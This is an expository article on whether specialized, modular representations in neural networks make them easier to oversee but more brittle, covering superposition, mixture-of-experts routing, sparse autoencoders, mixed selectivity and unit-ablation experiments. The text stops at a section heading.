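# Do specialized, modular representations make neural networks easier to oversee but more brittle?

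## What specialization, oversight and brittleness mean

Specialization in a neural network is the degree to which a part of the network serves one function and not others. A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of those connections (the weights), but nobody decides what each unit will do. In some trained networks, a few parts perform a function and do little else. In others, each function is spread across many parts, and each part contributes to many functions. The difference matters for AI safety because a specialized part should be easier to inspect but may also be easier to break.

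If a language model kept its medical knowledge in one identifiable part, an overseer could watch that part to see when the model draws on medicine, or delete the part from a copy meant for public use. But one fault there might wipe out all of that knowledge. If the knowledge were spread over the whole network, no small fault could do so much harm, but an overseer would have no particular part to watch.

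Researchers now deliberately build specialized models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English Wikipedia so that text labeled as biology changed only a reserved set of components, then set those components to zero. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a network one add-on module for each of four fields (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) and switched a module off to remove the matching ability. Both methods start at the beginning of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with a finished model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They added new parts to it, moved hazardous biological knowledge into those parts by further training, and then removed them. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test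 of such knowledge, fell by 48.4 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad academic test, changed by less than 3. Some of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the original parts, but the separation was good enough to show why brittleness is a concern, since corrupted weights in the added parts could accidentally cause the same kind of loss.

The idea that specialized networks are readable but fragile contains three claims. The legibility claim is that specialization raises legibility, which is how easily a person or an automated tool can tell correctly what a part of a network does. The robustness claim is that specialization lowers robustness, which is the network's ability to keep working under disturbance. The trade-off claim is that making a model more legible makes it less robust. This third claim does not follow from the first two, because one kind of specialization might raise legibility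 while a different kind lowers robustness, and some ways of making a model legible do not change the model.

Intuitively, specialization makes a network easier to oversee because a part with one job needs one label, while a part with twenty jobs needs a list and a rule for telling which item applies. It also seems to make the network more brittle, because a function that only one part performs has no backup. An intuition from engineering suggests that modularity can instead make a network less brittle. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that modules which work mostly on their own keep local failures from spreading and ignore input irrelevant to their job. Even if every part has a clear label, the parts may interact in ways nobody can follow, which would make the whole network hard to oversee.

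### Units, features, modules and experts

At the smallest scale, researchers measure the specialization of single units, or neurons. For image classifiers, they usually measure class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to all others, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (a response to that class alone). Neuroscientists often describe the opposite, mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to a combination of variables, often nonlinearly. For example, a neuron might fire for a red shape only when the animal is about to reach left.

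A common tool for studying language models is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers its units produce) to detect a property. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, limit the probe to the *k* neurons whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the property. The number of neurons the probe needs to succeed shows how widely the property is spread, from a single neuron (*k* = 1) to dozens.

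The next level up from the unit is the feature, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a geometric structure in a layer's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal effect on how the model handles it. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction. If a layer has 4,000 units, its activity at any moment is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and moving that point along one direction might make the model more likely to refuse a request. Because a direction can involve many units, a feature can be perfectly specialized even when no single unit is.

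A module is a group of units or weights that can be treated as one component, and an expert is a type of module described below. A network can be highly specialized at the level of neurons but much less so at the level of experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by their contribution on texts from fields such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25 percent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between two samples of text from the same field, and by 15 to 24 percent between fields. Yet those neurons belonged to experts that served several fields, so an observer who looked only at whole experts could have missed much of the specialization.

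A network can be modular in structure, in function, or both. Structural modularity means that units are densely connected within groups and sparsely connected between them. Functional modularity means that separate groups of units or weights do separate jobs, however they are wired. The standard measure of structural modularity, *Q*, is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share that random rewiring would produce. For two equal groups, it runs from 0, when every unit is connected to every other, to 1/2, when there are no connections between the groups. Functional modularity is harder to measure, because a group that has always worked with its neighbors may fail alone for reasons unrelated to specialization. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, devised three separate tests for it and found that even quite modular wiring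 can coexist with almost no division of labor.

### Superposition

Many units can't be given a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

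A layer with only two units shows how this works. Its activity can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with one unit's response as the horizontal position and the other's as the vertical. Two features can each have their own axis, so each unit has a single meaning. To store five features, the network can arrange them like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this pentagon in a tiny trained network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When one feature is active, a reading along its own spoke gives the full value. A reading along either neighboring spoke gives about 0.31 of that value even though the neighboring feature is absent, a false signal called interference. The two remaining spokes give negative readings, which a network can set to zero. The arrangement works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together.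 But it makes the units harder for a person to interpret, because both now respond to most of the five features.

Overlap alone does not make the storage useful, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that also requires a single decoding procedure to recover the value of every feature to within a stated error. The paper also shows why polysemantic units are weak evidence of superposition. If the two features that lay along the axes are both rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and the features do not interfere. Reversing the rotation makes each unit respond to only one feature again. Lecomte and colleagues, in work reviewed by Barez and colleagues, found that polysemantic units can also arise in networks that have enough units to give each feature its own.

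It also doesn't always make sense to ask what one unit means. Elhage and colleagues limit the question to layers where some operation acts on each unit separately, because only in those layers the network's design encourages features to line up with units. In the residual stream of a transformer (the running list of numbers to which every layer of a modern language model adds its output), no axis is special, so a feature may point in any direction.

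### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Designers adopted it mainly to save computation, but it also divides a model into countable parts, so it is prominent in the debate about specialization.

The layer receives a token as a list of numbers *x*. The router multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights and obtains one score per expert. The layer keeps the *K* experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight computed from its score. In the notation of Jin and colleagues:

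$$r(x) = W_r\,x, \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ holds the scores, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i*, $g_i(x)$ is its gate weight and *y* is the output of the layer. Many models add one or more shared experts that run for every token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains a model with 127 routed experts and one shared expert in each such layer. Eight experts are active per token, so each token uses about 1 billion of the model's 14 billion parameters. Herbst and colleagues call the ratio of active experts to all experts the routing sparsity, so a smaller number means sparser routing. It is 0.25 in the older model Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

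The formula does not tie an expert to a subject that a person would recognize. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which keeps all of them in use even if the data do not divide neatly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a first few layers that do not learn their routing. They assign experts using a fixed function of the token's identity number, so each expert there processes an arbitrary set of tokens. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a component called an "expert" has any expertise.

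### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. If the model represents many features in few dimensions through superposition, the SAE is an attempt to separate them.

The encoder takes an activation vector *x*, measured from its average, and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. It sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the *k* largest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the surviving features, each scaled by its strength:

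$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + D\,z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *z* lists the feature strengths, each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the *b* terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The default dictionary in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has four times as many features as the activation has dimensions (16,000 for a layer 4,000 units wide), and at most 64 can be active at once. An older design has no fixed limit and instead penalizes the sum of the strengths, but this also shrinks the strengths of features that are clearly present.

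The features have no names, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate each one most and propose a description, which may be wrong. The dictionary also has faults. For example, a general feature sometimes fails to activate when it should because a narrower one has absorbed its direction.

For the trade-off claim, it matters whether a fragile component is part of the working model. Experts in an MoE layer are part of it, so any fragility they bring is fragility in the model. An SAE used only for reading doesn't change the model, so any fragility is limited to the SAE itself.

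### What oversight requires

Oversight of a model's internals involves at least four tasks: identifying what a part does, predicting how the model will behave on untested inputs, editing one function without disturbing others, and monitoring the model while it runs. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats monitoring, control and prediction as separate applications of the field, and their requirements do differ.

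Shi and colleagues offer a scale of evidence about features that helps show how monitoring, editing and prediction differ. At the bottom, a decoder can extract information about a feature from the activations. Higher up, intervening on the feature changes the model's behavior in the expected way. At the top, an account built from features correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to. Evidence near the bottom can be enough for monitoring, since an alarm that reliably goes off when a model discusses nerve agents is useful even if the model never uses the signal that triggers it. Editing needs causal evidence, and prediction needs evidence near the top. Even causal evidence may not be enough for editing. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests isn't necessarily the only place where the model represents refusal, so an edit there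 could leave other representations of refusal in place.

Legibility therefore involves several tasks, and specialization may make some of them easier but not others. A result about how well people can label neurons is direct evidence about reading, but only indirect evidence about the other three tasks.

### Five kinds of robustness

Brittleness also needs a careful definition. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model or monitor was trained on and the data it receives in use, so the term covers very different situations. The table describes five kinds of robustness, using the example of an imaginary network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays.

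| Kind of robustness | What the network has to withstand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Natural or random disturbances of familiar inputs | The image is blurred or grainy |
| Worst-case | Small disturbances chosen to cause error (adversarial examples) | Someone alters a few pixels to flip the diagnosis |
| Compositional shift | New combinations of elements that each occurred in training | A patient has two familiar diseases that never appeared together |
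| Covariate shift | New inputs for the same task | The images come from another hospital's scanner |
| Damage | Removal or perturbation of units, weights or experts | A fault silences 5 percent of the units |

There is no reason to expect specialization to push all five in the same direction. A network with one module per disease might correctly diagnose a patient who has two diseases, because each module can do its usual work, but lose the ability to diagnose one of them if a fault hits that module. Deleting units at random also tests something different from deleting the units most important to one function. And a mediocre network has fewer points to lose, so a small drop can make it look sturdier than a better network that still outperforms it after the disturbance.

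Monitors need to be tested separately from the network. If the new scanner changes the network's activations but not its diagnoses, a probe trained on the old activations may stop working even though the network has passed its test under covariate shift.

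## What theory predicts about dedicated and shared codes

Whether a dedicated code is more fragile than a shared one depends on the disturbance. A code is the pattern of activity that stands for a piece of information. A dedicated code gives each piece its own units, while a shared code uses the same units for many pieces.

### One unit or sixteen

Suppose a network must carry one signal with a fixed energy of *A* = 1, where energy is the sum of the squared activities. It can put the signal on one unit with an activity of 1, or spread it over *k* = 16 units with an activity of 0.25 each, since 16 × 0.25² = 1. A later layer reads the one-unit code directly and reads the sixteen-unit code by adding up the activities, which total 4.

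If every unit fluctuates at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of σ, the one-unit code has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/σ. In the sixteen-unit code the fluctuations partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √16 × σ = 4σ. The ratio is then 4/(4σ) = 1/σ, so spreading the signal across units doesn't change it.

The tie depends on the noise being independent. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) point out in their review *Neural population coding* that averaging can remove only part of the noise that neurons share. If each pair of the sixteen units had a noise correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 4σ to about 6.3σ, and the spread code would be more than a third worse than the single unit.

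An adversary can do more harm than noise because it can push every unit the same way. If it can shift each unit by up to 0.1, the one-unit reading moves by 0.1, or 10 percent of its signal, and the sixteen-unit reading moves by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, or 40 percent of its signal of 4. In general, this attack does √*k* times as much harm to a signal spread over *k* units as to a signal in one unit. If the limit of 0.1 instead applies to the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the adversary can shift each of the sixteen units by only 0.025, and both readings move by 10 percent. An adversary that can change only one unit, but by a full 1, shifts the one-unit reading by 100 percent and the sixteen-unit reading by 25 percent. Real attackers usually alter the input instead of the units, so which limit is realistic depends on how the layers between the input and the units pass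 the change along.

Deleting one unit removes the whole signal from a one-unit code but only about 6 percent of it from a sixteen-unit code. If each unit has a 5 percent chance of failing, however, both codes lose 5 percent of the signal on average. The one-unit code loses everything one time in twenty, while the sixteen-unit code often loses a little but has less than a 1 percent chance of losing a quarter or more. The sixteen-unit code is therefore safer for a function that must never be lost completely.

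Specialization does not by itself make units fragile. All sixteen units in the example do the same single job, so each is as specialized as the lone unit, but they survive damage because they are redundant. This redundancy takes up space, so a layer of 4,000 units has room for only 250 features with sixteen units each.

A network can save space by letting features share units. Sixteen signals can share sixteen units without interfering if their directions are at right angles. If each signal has the same strength on every unit (with varying signs), deleting one unit weakens all sixteen signals by about 6 percent and makes each leak into the others by about the same amount. If each signal had its own unit, the deletion would destroy one signal and leave the other fifteen intact.

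### Interference when features outnumber dimensions

Right angles run out when a layer has to store more features than it has dimensions. Let $f_i$ be the direction of feature *i*, with a length of 1, and let $a_i$ be how strongly the feature is active. The layer's activity is the sum of the active directions, $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$. A reading along the direction of feature *j* then gives

$$f_j \cdot h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

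The first term on the right is the true value, and the remaining terms are interference. Each other active feature *i* adds $a_i$ times the inner product of $f_i$ and $f_j$, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The false reading of 0.31 in the pentagon described earlier is the cosine of 72 degrees.

In a large layer these terms are small on average. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, equally likely to be positive or negative. If *d* = 4,000, that is about 0.016. When 40 other features are active at full strength, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1, so the network can filter them out with a threshold such as 0.5.

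An adversary can choose which features are active. Suppose the layer stores 16,000 features in random directions and the adversary activates the 40 that overlap most with feature *j*. Each overlap is about 0.05 and all have the same sign, so they add up to about 2, twice the reading that feature *j* would produce if it were active.

Training does little to prevent this, because it minimizes the average error on ordinary data. For a simplified linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the error as a balance of two terms:

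$$L \;\sim\; \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction the network assigns to feature *i*, and $I_i$ is how much that feature matters to the task. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. A purely linear network never gains by overlapping its features, but overlap can help when the output passes through a ReLU and the features are sparse. Negative interference then adds no error when only one feature is active, as in the pentagon, and a negative offset can remove small positive interference too. Serious errors require several features to be active at once, and two independent features that are each active 1 percent of the time occur together in only one of 10,000 inputs. The network therefore performs better overall with overlapping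 features, at the risk of errors that ordinary data seldom reveal. Elhage and colleagues note that this may remain true even with unlimited data, because the best solution for sparse data still uses superposition.

The same formula covers attacks too small to activate any feature fully. If an attacker changes the features by a total size of λ, the reading of feature *j* can move by at most λ times the Euclidean length of its list of overlaps. Without superposition, that list contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so its length is 1. In the pentagon, the list is 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, with a length of about 1.58, so an attack of the same size can move the pre-ReLU reading 58 percent further. For *n* features arranged evenly in *d* dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{n/d}$, so vulnerability grows with the number of features per dimension.

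Giving each feature its own dimension should make a network both easier to read and harder to attack. This prediction contradicts the idea that specialization makes networks brittle. Elhage and colleagues found the expected pattern when they attacked toy networks, but they hesitate to attribute adversarial examples in practice to superposition, where features share dimensions, because other theories explain those examples without it.

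### What mixing makes possible

Interference is a side effect of limited space, but some mixing is useful in itself. For example, two binary variables, color (*x* = 1 for red, 0 for blue) and shape (*y* = 1 for a square, 0 for a circle), produce four cases, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them into "yes" and "no". A linear readout is the simplest device that could make such a division. It takes a weighted sum of the units' activities and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

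Suppose the network has two pure units, one for color and one for shape. A linear readout can then make 14 of the 16 divisions. It cannot pick out the cases that are red or square but not both (the exclusive-or, or XOR), or make the opposite division. To see why XOR fails, let *u* and *v* be the weights and *t* the threshold. The readout must output "no" for a blue circle, whose weighted sum is 0, so *t* is at least 0. It must output "yes" for a red circle and for a blue square, so *u* and *v* must each exceed *t*. But then *u* + *v* also exceeds *t*, and the readout wrongly outputs "yes" for a red square.

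Adding a third unit that computes the product *xy*, and so responds only to red squares, makes all 16 divisions possible. XOR, for example, is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. Miller and Fusi (2013) use the same problem to argue that neurons with mixed selectivity help the readout rather than confuse it. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain why geometrically in *Mixed selectivity*. Pure units place the four cases at the corners of a flat rectangle, where no straight cut separates one diagonal pair from the other. A nonlinear mixed unit lifts one corner out of the plane, which turns the rectangle into a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any set of its corners from the rest.

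The mixing has to be nonlinear. A unit that responds to *x* + *y* also mixes the two variables, but it only tilts the rectangle and leaves it flat. A unit can therefore be polysemantic, and so hard to label, without adding to what the readout can do.

The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows quickly with the number of variables. With three binary variables, pure units support 104 of the 256 possible divisions. With four, they support 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3 percent. Having a unit for each variable and each product of variables would support every division, but the number of units roughly doubles with each added variable, from 15 for four variables to more than a million for twenty. Tye and colleagues therefore argue that a brain circuit cannot hold all mixtures at once, and they suggest that it selects the ones it needs from moment to moment.

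### Why mixing can harm generalization

The product unit can also keep a readout from generalizing to new shapes. Suppose someone trains a linear readout to detect red, using only squares. On squares, the product unit always has the same value as the color unit. A training method that maximizes the margin between red and non-red squares will therefore weight the two units equally, and the readout will answer "yes" when *x* + *xy* exceeds 1. For a red circle the sum is exactly 1, so the slightest noise decides the answer. With the two pure units alone, the readout would have learned to use only *x*, and it would work as well on circles as on squares.

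The failure is complete if each of the network's four units responds to only one case. The units for red and blue circles are inactive during training on squares, so the readout never learns to use them.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained a network to represent five underlying variables in a tangled, highly nonlinear code. The code had close to 200 dimensions, and only about 4 percent of its units were active for any one input. A classifier trained on this code using half of the variables' range was accurate on that half, but its accuracy collapsed on the other. They then fed the code to a second network and trained it on several classification tasks. The second network untangled the variables, and classifiers trained on half of the range now worked on the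 rest.

A color readout transfers to new shapes because red lies in the same direction whatever the shape. This does not require each unit to have a single meaning. If we rotate the flat rectangle so that every unit responds to both color and shape, a readout trained on squares still works on circles. The loss of generalization therefore comes from nonlinear mixing, not from polysemantic units as such. Many probes are linear readouts, so nonlinear mixing is one reason a probe may fail on new data while the model still works.

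*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud et al., 2026) also shows the tension between flexibility and generalization. It compares two simulated groups of neurons that could both solve the XOR problem. In the random group, each neuron had a random mixture of sensitivities to color, shape and XOR. In the minimal group, neurons responded strongly only to XOR. A linear readout could recover all three variables from the random group, but an XOR readout trained on one color performed at chance on the other. In the minimal group, the XOR readout transferred fully between colors, needed fewer neurons and was less affected by noise. But a linear readout could not recover color or shape from the minimal group, so this group would be of little use if the rule changed to "respond to red".

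Whether a neuron is specialized always depends on which variables are considered. A neuron in the minimal group is pure if the variable is the rule, but mixed if the variables are color and shape. An observer who considers the wrong variables may therefore see only mixed neurons in a network that is cleanly specialized for others.

### When mixed codes make fewer errors

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, ask how often noise makes the brain mistake one stimulus for another, whereas Miller and Fusi's argument concerns what a readout can compute. They describe a stimulus by *K* features with *n* possible values each. In a code of order *O*, each neuron responds to one combination of *O* feature values, and the code has a neuron for every such combination. A code is pure at order 1 and fully mixed at order *K*.

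The number of neurons $D_O$, the energy $P_O$ used per stimulus, and the distance $\Delta_O$ between the two most similar patterns of activity are then

$$D_O = \binom{K}{O} n^O, \qquad P_O = \binom{K}{O}, \qquad \Delta_O^2 = 2\binom{K-1}{O-1}$$

Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2*O*/*K*. The more features each neuron combines, the further apart the patterns are for the same energy, and the more noise it takes to turn one into another.

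With two colors and two shapes (*K* = 2, *n* = 2), both codes need four neurons. In the pure code, a red square activates the "red" and "square" neurons, for an energy of 2. A red circle also activates the "red" neuron, and the squared distance between the two patterns is 2. In the mixed code, each stimulus activates one neuron of its own. The squared distance is still 2, but the energy is only 1, so the network can double its energy to match the pure code's, which moves the patterns further apart. This greatly reduces errors because the probability of a random fluctuation falls steeply with its size. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, the approximation given by Johnston and colleagues implies more than 20,000 times as many errors for the pure code as for the mixed one.

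The main disadvantage of mixing is that it requires more neurons. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons and a fully mixed code needs a million. Johnston and colleagues therefore also counted the energy needed to maintain each code's neurons. Some degree of mixing still outperformed the pure code once the total energy exceeded $n^2K^2$, and the best order of mixing often lay between pure and fully mixed.

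Fully mixed codes also have disadvantages. They produce few errors, but the errors are random, so a stimulus is as likely to be mistaken for a very different one as for a similar one. When Johnston and colleagues measured mean squared error instead of the number of errors, pure and lightly mixed codes did better at low energy. Noise that enters before the encoding can also favor purer codes, if it turns the stimulus into a very different one. A fully mixed code may also be hard to generalize from, because all its patterns are equally far apart.

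These results need not conflict with the simulations of Wójcik and colleagues, in which the minimal neurons resisted noise better than the randomly mixed ones. The tasks are different. Johnston and colleagues require the code to distinguish every stimulus from every other, while the XOR task requires only one yes-or-no answer, so neurons can resist noise better by using all their activity to encode that answer and none to encode color and shape separately. Mixing therefore helps against noise when a network has to keep all its information, but dedicated units help when it needs only a known part.

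The fully mixed code also shows that a code can resist noise without resisting damage. It combines features as thoroughly as possible, yet it is extremely specialized. Each stimulus has only one neuron, so the death of that neuron erases the stimulus. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of how flies learn smells, makes this point about an imaginary fly with one cell per odor, which could recognize no more than about 2,000 odors and would miss an odor whenever its cell failed to respond. Johnston and colleagues note that one can rotate the fully mixed code so that nearly every neuron helps represent every stimulus. The rotation preserves the distances between patterns and the resistance to independent noise, but no stimulus depends on a single neuron any longer.

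### Modules and the amount of training data

Modularity may also affect robustness by changing what a network can learn from limited data. A table for a function of ten inputs, each with ten possible values, needs ten billion entries. If the function is a sum of five smaller functions of two inputs each, five tables of 100 entries each are enough. A learner that uses this structure needs far fewer examples and can also handle combinations of inputs missing from its training data.

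Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They approximate a network as a linear function of its parameters, which lets them calculate its expected error exactly. For a monolithic network (one without separate modules), the number of training examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with *m*, the number of dimensions along which the input varies. Their modular network instead adds up the outputs of *M* modules:

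$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat{y}_j\big(\hat{U}_j^{\top} x\big)$$

The matrix $\hat{U}_j$ reduces the *m*-dimensional input to a few numbers, and module *j* receives only those. In this model, once there are more training examples than parameters, the expected error no longer depends on *m*, so neither does the number of examples needed.

The theorem assumes that the task itself is a sum of modules, each of which depends on a few directions in the input. It does not address whether training will find those directions, which is difficult in practice. On an artificial task built from sums of sine waves, an ordinary modular network needed more data than a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a learning rule that sets the initial $\hat{U}_j$ before the main training begins. The rule searches for directions along which small weights can fit the data, because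 they reasoned that wrong directions require large weights. With this rule the modular network did best, although it still needed more data as the input size grew.

Another experiment tested compositional shift. Each network had to classify six small photographs at once, and no combination of classes in the test had occurred in training. The monolithic network classified 42.6 percent of the photographs correctly, the ordinary modular network 45.3 percent, and the modular network with the learning rule 49.9 percent. The setup favored modularity, since the modules were identical and the task was the same job repeated six times.

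In another test, the training images were noisy but the test images were clean. At a moderate noise level, accuracy fell from 50.5 to 34.7 percent for the network with the learning rule, from 45.7 to 34.7 percent for the ordinary modular network, and from 42.9 to 31.8 percent for the monolithic network. Both modular networks were still more accurate than the monolithic one, but matching the modules to the task no longer helped, perhaps because noisy data made the right directions harder to find.

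### When the modules do not match the data

The example of color and shape also shows what happens when new data have a different structure from the modules. Suppose one module sees only color, another sees only shape, and the network adds their outputs. This works for any rule in which color and shape contribute separately. If the new data follow the XOR rule, the network can do no better than output 1/2 for every input, which is equivalent to guessing. More data will not help, because no sum of a function of color and a function of shape equals XOR. A monolithic network could learn the new rule, although it might have needed more examples to learn the old one.

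A milder mismatch occurs when the rule stays the same but the inputs change. If the change in the input lies entirely outside the directions that $\hat{U}_j$ selects, the output of module *j* stays the same. This is a precise version of Salatiello's point that modules can ignore irrelevant input. In the chest X-ray example, a module that uses only the heart region would be unaffected by a new scanner that alters the edges of the image. If the scanner alters how the heart looks, the theorem gives no reason to expect the module to handle the change better than any other network.

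The theory therefore makes a different prediction for each kind of robustness, and each one depends on conditions that experiments can check.

| Kind of robustness | Prediction | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Concentrating or spreading a signal makes no difference under independent noise. Mixed codes make fewer errors when the network must tell all stimuli apart. | Noise that units share hurts spread signals. Dedicated units do better when the task needs only one distinction. |
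| Worst-case | Dedicated codes do better, because features that do not overlap cannot interfere. | An attacker who can make a large change to a few units does more harm to a dedicated code. |
| Compositional shift | Modules do better, and so do codes in which each variable keeps the same direction. | Modules fail if the new rule depends on an interaction between inputs that separate modules handle. |
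| Covariate shift | There is no general prediction. Modules are immune to changes outside the inputs they use. | The advantage disappears if the shift alters the inputs a module relies on. |
| Damage | Spread codes lose a little of many functions, while dedicated codes lose all of a few. | Backup copies protect a dedicated code, at the cost of more units. |

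## Experiments that change how selective single units are

To find out whether selectivity itself affects robustness, researchers need to compare networks that have the same design and training data but differ in how selective their units are. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained such networks in 2020, and their study is still the most direct test of the idea that specialized units are brittle. Earlier experiments deleted units from trained networks, and their results were hard to interpret.

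### Deleting units from finished networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for its preferred class, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest scores 1/3. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each filter counts as one unit, and its activity is its response averaged over all positions.

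Morcos and colleagues then silenced units by fixing their activity at zero. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the harm done by silencing it (the correlation was 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing a more selective unit tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers.

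Memorization was a better predictor of fragility. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were deleted than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and correctly labeled data, the five that generalized best also withstood deletion better than the five that generalized worst. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activity during training, made networks more robust to deletion and their units less selective. But it also changes much else in a network, so this comparison can't show that lower selectivity made the networks more robust.

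The effect of deleting selective units also depends on which layer they are in. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) deleted units from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, after training it on the full ImageNet dataset. Deleting the most selective units did less harm than deleting random units in the early and middle layers, but more harm in the last group of layers.

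A network can depend on a few units whether or not they are selective. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of 21 language models by how much noise in the input changed their activity, then silenced them in order, starting with the most sensitive. One 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 as the capital of France after losing one neuron, 0.46 after losing two and 0.000005 after losing three. The result shows that a very large model can depend on a handful of units although nobody designed it to, but not that specialized neurons are weak points, because Qin and colleagues selected neurons for sensitivity.

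Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, explain that deleting a unit can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units at all, because the network has already learned to rely on that unit. Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance, so a researcher who deleted units one at a time from the sixteen-unit code described earlier might conclude that specialized units hardly matter.

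### Controlling selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos instead made selectivity part of what the network is trained to achieve. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class *c*. The other term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the mean selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos average the index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. A positive α rewards selectivity, a negative α discourages it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. The term excludes the output layer because its units have to be class-selective.

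Networks needed much less selectivity than they normally learn. ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, had a mean selectivity index of 0.35 when trained normally on Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes), and it classified 51.6 percent of clean test images correctly. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. Accuracy dropped below its normal level only when the index was down to about 0.10. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 percent at α = 5.

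The penalty might shift selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units, instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty may therefore have made features near the output harder to find in single units without making them less specialized.

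These results suggest that a network's most selective units may have little to do with how it works, so labeling them may not help people understand it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) uses the results to argue against relying on the intuitive appeal of single neurons. But the experiments did not test how well people could understand the networks, so they are only indirect evidence about legibility.

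### Corrupted images

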